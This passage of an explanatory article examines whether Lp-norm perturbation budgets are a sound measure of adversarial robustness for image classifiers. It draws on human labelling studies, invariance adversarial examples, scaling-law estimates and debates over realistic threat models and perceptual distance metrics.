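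More recent comparisons still find large gaps between average and worst-case robustness. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. In the worst case over the attacks, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average results had improved. This result depends heavily on the largest strengths tested, since any classifier fails once the attacker can change enough of the image. *Auto-ART* itself reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading models, across L1, L2, L-infinity and other kinds of change. It is a preprint by a single researcher, so the exact figure needs confirmation.

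The RobustBench documentation on Ecosyste.ms also reports accuracy under a change outside the three distances, heavy artificial fog. On 1,000 foggy CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network was 74.4% accurate, while three networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks were only 22% to 39% accurate. This result is an exception, as adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

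## Whether a small distance means an unchanged image

Every result under L0, L2 or L-infinity rests on the assumption that an image within the budget has the same correct label as the original. A test of robust accuracy compares the network's answer for the altered image with the original's label, and nobody checks what the altered image now shows. If O(x) is the label that people would give to x, the assumption is

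$$\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; O(x') = O(x)$$

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ask whether images a small distance apart always look alike, and whether images that look alike are always a small distance apart. If an image within the budget can show something else, a defence may train a network to give wrong answers. If an image outside the budget can still look the same, the defence does not protect the network against it.

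### Similar images that are far apart

A white vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 high on a black background looks much like an MNIST 1. Moving it one pixel to the right turns its left column black and the column just beyond its right edge white. This changes 40 pixels by 1 each, so the L0 distance is 40, the L2 distance is √40 ≈ 6.3, and the L-infinity distance is 1. A person would hardly notice the shift, but its L2 distance is 3.6 times the average of 1.76 at which CW2 produced a chosen wrong label on MNIST.

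| Change to the stroke | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move it one pixel sideways | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Move it five pixels sideways | 80 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Erase it | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |

Erasing the stroke gives the same three distances as moving it by one pixel. All three compare each pixel only with the pixel at the same position in the other image, so they can't measure whether the white has moved to a neighboring pixel.

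Real digits of different classes can be closer together than this. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) searched MNIST for the nearest pairs from different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. He found a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels, and a 7 and a 9 with an L2 distance of 3.21, about half that of the moved stroke. The image halfway between the 7 and the 9 is about 1.6 from each, so no classifier can keep both digits' labels for every change within a larger L2 budget.

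Rotation has a similar effect on photographs. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted, which led a network to classify a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In both cases at least 3,010 of the 3,072 entries changed, the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87, and the L2 distance was at least 15.83, more than 30 times the customary budget of 0.5. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained within an L-infinity budget are still vulnerable to small rotations and translations.

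### What people see in nearby images

To test the other direction, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States and ran a separate study for each distance. Each participant sorted 25 images into ten classes and saw only one of three kinds: unaltered images, images altered to fool a network, or images altered by a similar distance, but to fool people as well as a network. The networks came from Mądry and colleagues, who had trained them adversarially.

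For L0, the researchers used JSMA to fool the network alone, which altered 4.9% of the pixels on average. To fool people as well, one of them edited the digits by hand and altered 4.5%, or about 35 pixels. For the CIFAR-10 studies, they ran gradient attacks that kept the image structurally similar to the original in one condition and made it as dissimilar as possible in the other.

| Distance | Dataset | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool both |
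|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label. The L0 result is the most convincing because the hand edits changed no more pixels than JSMA did, yet people confidently read the edited digits as other digits. An L0 budget large enough for JSMA therefore also allows edits that change an image's correct label.

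The CIFAR-10 results are less relevant to current tests. Sharif and colleagues chose an L2 distance of 6, which is 12 times the customary budget, because they found no accepted upper limit. Their L-infinity distance of 0.1, taken from Goodfellow and colleagues' work on preprocessed images, is about three times the customary 8/255. They acknowledge that changes within smaller budgets might not fool people, and they don't claim that published adversarial examples were visibly different from the originals.

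### MNIST digits that change within the budget

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for altered images that people label differently from the originals but a robust network does not. They call these invariance adversarial examples. A standard test counts the network's answer as correct because it matches the original image's label.

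Their attack, which doesn't use the network, takes training digits from other classes, shifts and rotates them slightly, and picks the one closest to the original image. For L0, it then divides the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and changes only some of those clusters, so that an 8 can become a 3 by losing parts of its left side. For L-infinity, it moves the original towards the other digit as far as the distance limit allows.

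Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. The last three columns give the share of successfully changed digits that each network labelled the same way as the people.

| Attack | People agreed on a new label | Ordinary network | Trained with PGD at 0.3 | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 26 pixels on average | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
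| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

The ordinary network agreed with people most often in every row. The percentages for 0.3 rest on only about 21 images, but the direction is the same throughout. (For L0, the paper also reports 34 of 100 images with the old label and 18 without agreement, which brings the total to 107, so at least one of these counts is wrong.)

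When one of the researchers edited digits by hand, people agreed on a new label for 26% of them with a budget of 0.3 and 88% with a budget of 0.4. The customary budget of 0.3 is therefore large enough to change the class of some digits. Fawzi and colleagues accept that a budget of about 0.1 is too small to change the class of nearly black-and-white images like these.

The clearest case is a network formally proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically changed digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on 63%. On the 50 hand-edited digits, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps the original label even when the change to the image has made that label wrong.

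A network can resist changes of up to 0.4 per pixel by rounding each pixel to black or white. If an editor dims the old stroke to 0.6 and draws a new one at 0.4, rounding restores the original digit, but a person may see a different one. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of pixels above 0.5 as an example of a feature that is too robust. It helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and stays the same when pixels change by up to 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Because MNIST contains only clean, centred digits, a network can rely on such features without losing accuracy on its test set.

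They also trained networks with PGD at L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the budget rose, the networks resisted ordinary attacks better but agreed less with people on the changed digits. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse on the changed digits than an undefended one. Randomly rotating and shifting the training images helped, but networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

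Suppose the nearest image with a different correct label is at distance ε\*. Training with a perturbation budget above ε\* teaches the network to mislabel that image. Training with a budget below ε\* avoids this but leaves out images that look the same and lie farther away, such as the moved stroke. A larger budget therefore helps only up to ε\*, which differs from image to image.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends graphing robust accuracy against the perturbation budget instead of reporting a single number. The graph gives more information, but high accuracy at large budgets can mean that the network fails to respond to real changes in the image.

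### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Current networks have a robust accuracy of less than 75% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much of the remaining gap larger networks and more data could close. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and varied the quality of the images. For perfect synthetic images, one of their formulas for the loss is

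$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. The formula implies that accuracy levels off near 90%. It also predicted the loss well on two sets of synthetic images not used in the fitting, and it suggests increasing N and D at about the same rate.

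They estimate that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the kind current in 2024. Their largest training run took just over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by nearly nine orders of magnitude. The plateau is much less certain than the finding that improving current methods by scaling them up takes a very large amount of computation.

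To find out why accuracy might level off, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three team members labelled the attacked images and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images. If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Some of their mistakes come from the small, blurry originals, but they were 25% less accurate on the attacked versions than on the originals, so the attack accounts for most of the mistakes.

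Bartoldson and colleagues also counted the images that no longer show their original class. They treated an image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

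These shares are rough because there were only three labellers, all from the research team. They also depend on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that adversarial examples made on robust networks fool people more often. The 90% plateau and the 90% human accuracy may match partly by coincidence, since the two estimates have different sources of error. Even so, a score of 100% is probably the wrong goal at 8/255. But the invalid images account for only about a quarter of the network's errors, so most of the gap still comes from the network misclassifying valid images.

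### Whether real attackers keep to a small distance

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that these budgets have little to do with security. In more than fifty papers on defences, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to work this way and found no compelling example.

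Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Spammers compose their images from scratch. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, and their viewers don't mind the cropping. An attacker may not need to change an image at all, and can instead submit ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training can make this attack easier. An attacker would need about 8 attempts on average against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, compared with 21 against the same kind of network trained ordinarily.

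They also attacked Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network without any limit on distance. Changing only background pixels more than two pixels from the digit's bright strokes reduced the network's accuracy to 0% and left the digit intact. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle caused an error after a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the network. Raising the distance limit to include these attacks wouldn't work, because the limit would then also include images of other digits.

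Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about ordinary test error. He argues that attackers care about how easily they can find and repeat an error, not just how common errors are. FGSM finds one directly for most undefended networks. The right balance between accuracy on ordinary inputs and resistance to attack therefore depends on how often attackers appear. In a comparison the paper reproduces, one defended network was preferable to an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of the inputs came from an attacker using the specified method.

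Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, answer the broader criticism by arguing that a precise limit on the perturbation makes claims about robustness testable. They concede that a network that resists small perturbations may not resist realistic attacks, but think that one that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. Croce and colleagues likewise call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) adds that formal proofs need an exactly specified set of images, and that the same methods can cover rotations by limiting the angle instead of the pixel changes.

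Gilmer and colleagues have the better argument about security. The background attack shows that a network can do well against perturbations within the distance limit and still fail on digits that anyone can read, so robust accuracy is poor evidence that a deployed system is safe. But their examples don't refute the case for using small perturbations as a minimum test. An attacker who is free to change an image in any way can also make small changes, so a network that fails under a small limit has a weakness the attacker could exploit, provided they control individual pixels and can find the perturbation. Someone who puts stickers on a sign often can't meet these conditions.

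The minimum test also requires a budget small enough that no allowed change alters the image's correct label. On MNIST, a budget of 0.1 seems to meet this requirement, but 0.4 clearly doesn't, and a network that agreed with people on every image would fail the test at that budget. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the test is mostly sound, but probably not for the last several percentage points of accuracy.

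### Perceptual distances

One alternative is to measure similarity in a way that is closer to human vision. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images x and y:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ² is the variance, and σ_xy is the covariance, which is high when the two images are bright in the same places. The constants c₁ and c₂, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1. Programs usually average the index over many small windows.

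When SSIM is computed over the whole image as a single window, moving the stroke by one pixel gives a score of 0.48 and erasing it gives 0.001. SSIM therefore separates two changes that have the same L0, L2 and L-infinity distances. But moving the stroke by two pixels leaves no overlap with its original position, and the score falls to −0.04, slightly below the score for erasing it.

Sharif and colleagues found the same weakness in photographs. The slightly rotated image of a horse had an SSIM of only 0.36 with the original. Two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, while one of them scored only 0.77 with a noisy copy of itself. A portrait scored 0.95 with a version showing another person's face. A threshold on SSIM, like one on any of the three distances, would therefore exclude some harmless changes and admit some that alter the subject.

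Learned measures such as LPIPS compare images by the features a trained neural network computes, instead of by their pixels. Gilmer and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the measure relies on the kind of network whose robustness it is meant to test. According to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, an attacker could fool the classifier and the similarity network at the same time, so a guarantee based on the learned measure would be unsound.

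Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance measure is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, we could classify any digit correctly by comparing it with one example of each class and choosing the nearest. An imperfect measure could still be an improvement, but someone has to check it against human judgement, so Sharif and colleagues recommend studies with people. Such studies can cover a few hundred test images, but not the millions of perturbed images that adversarial training produces.
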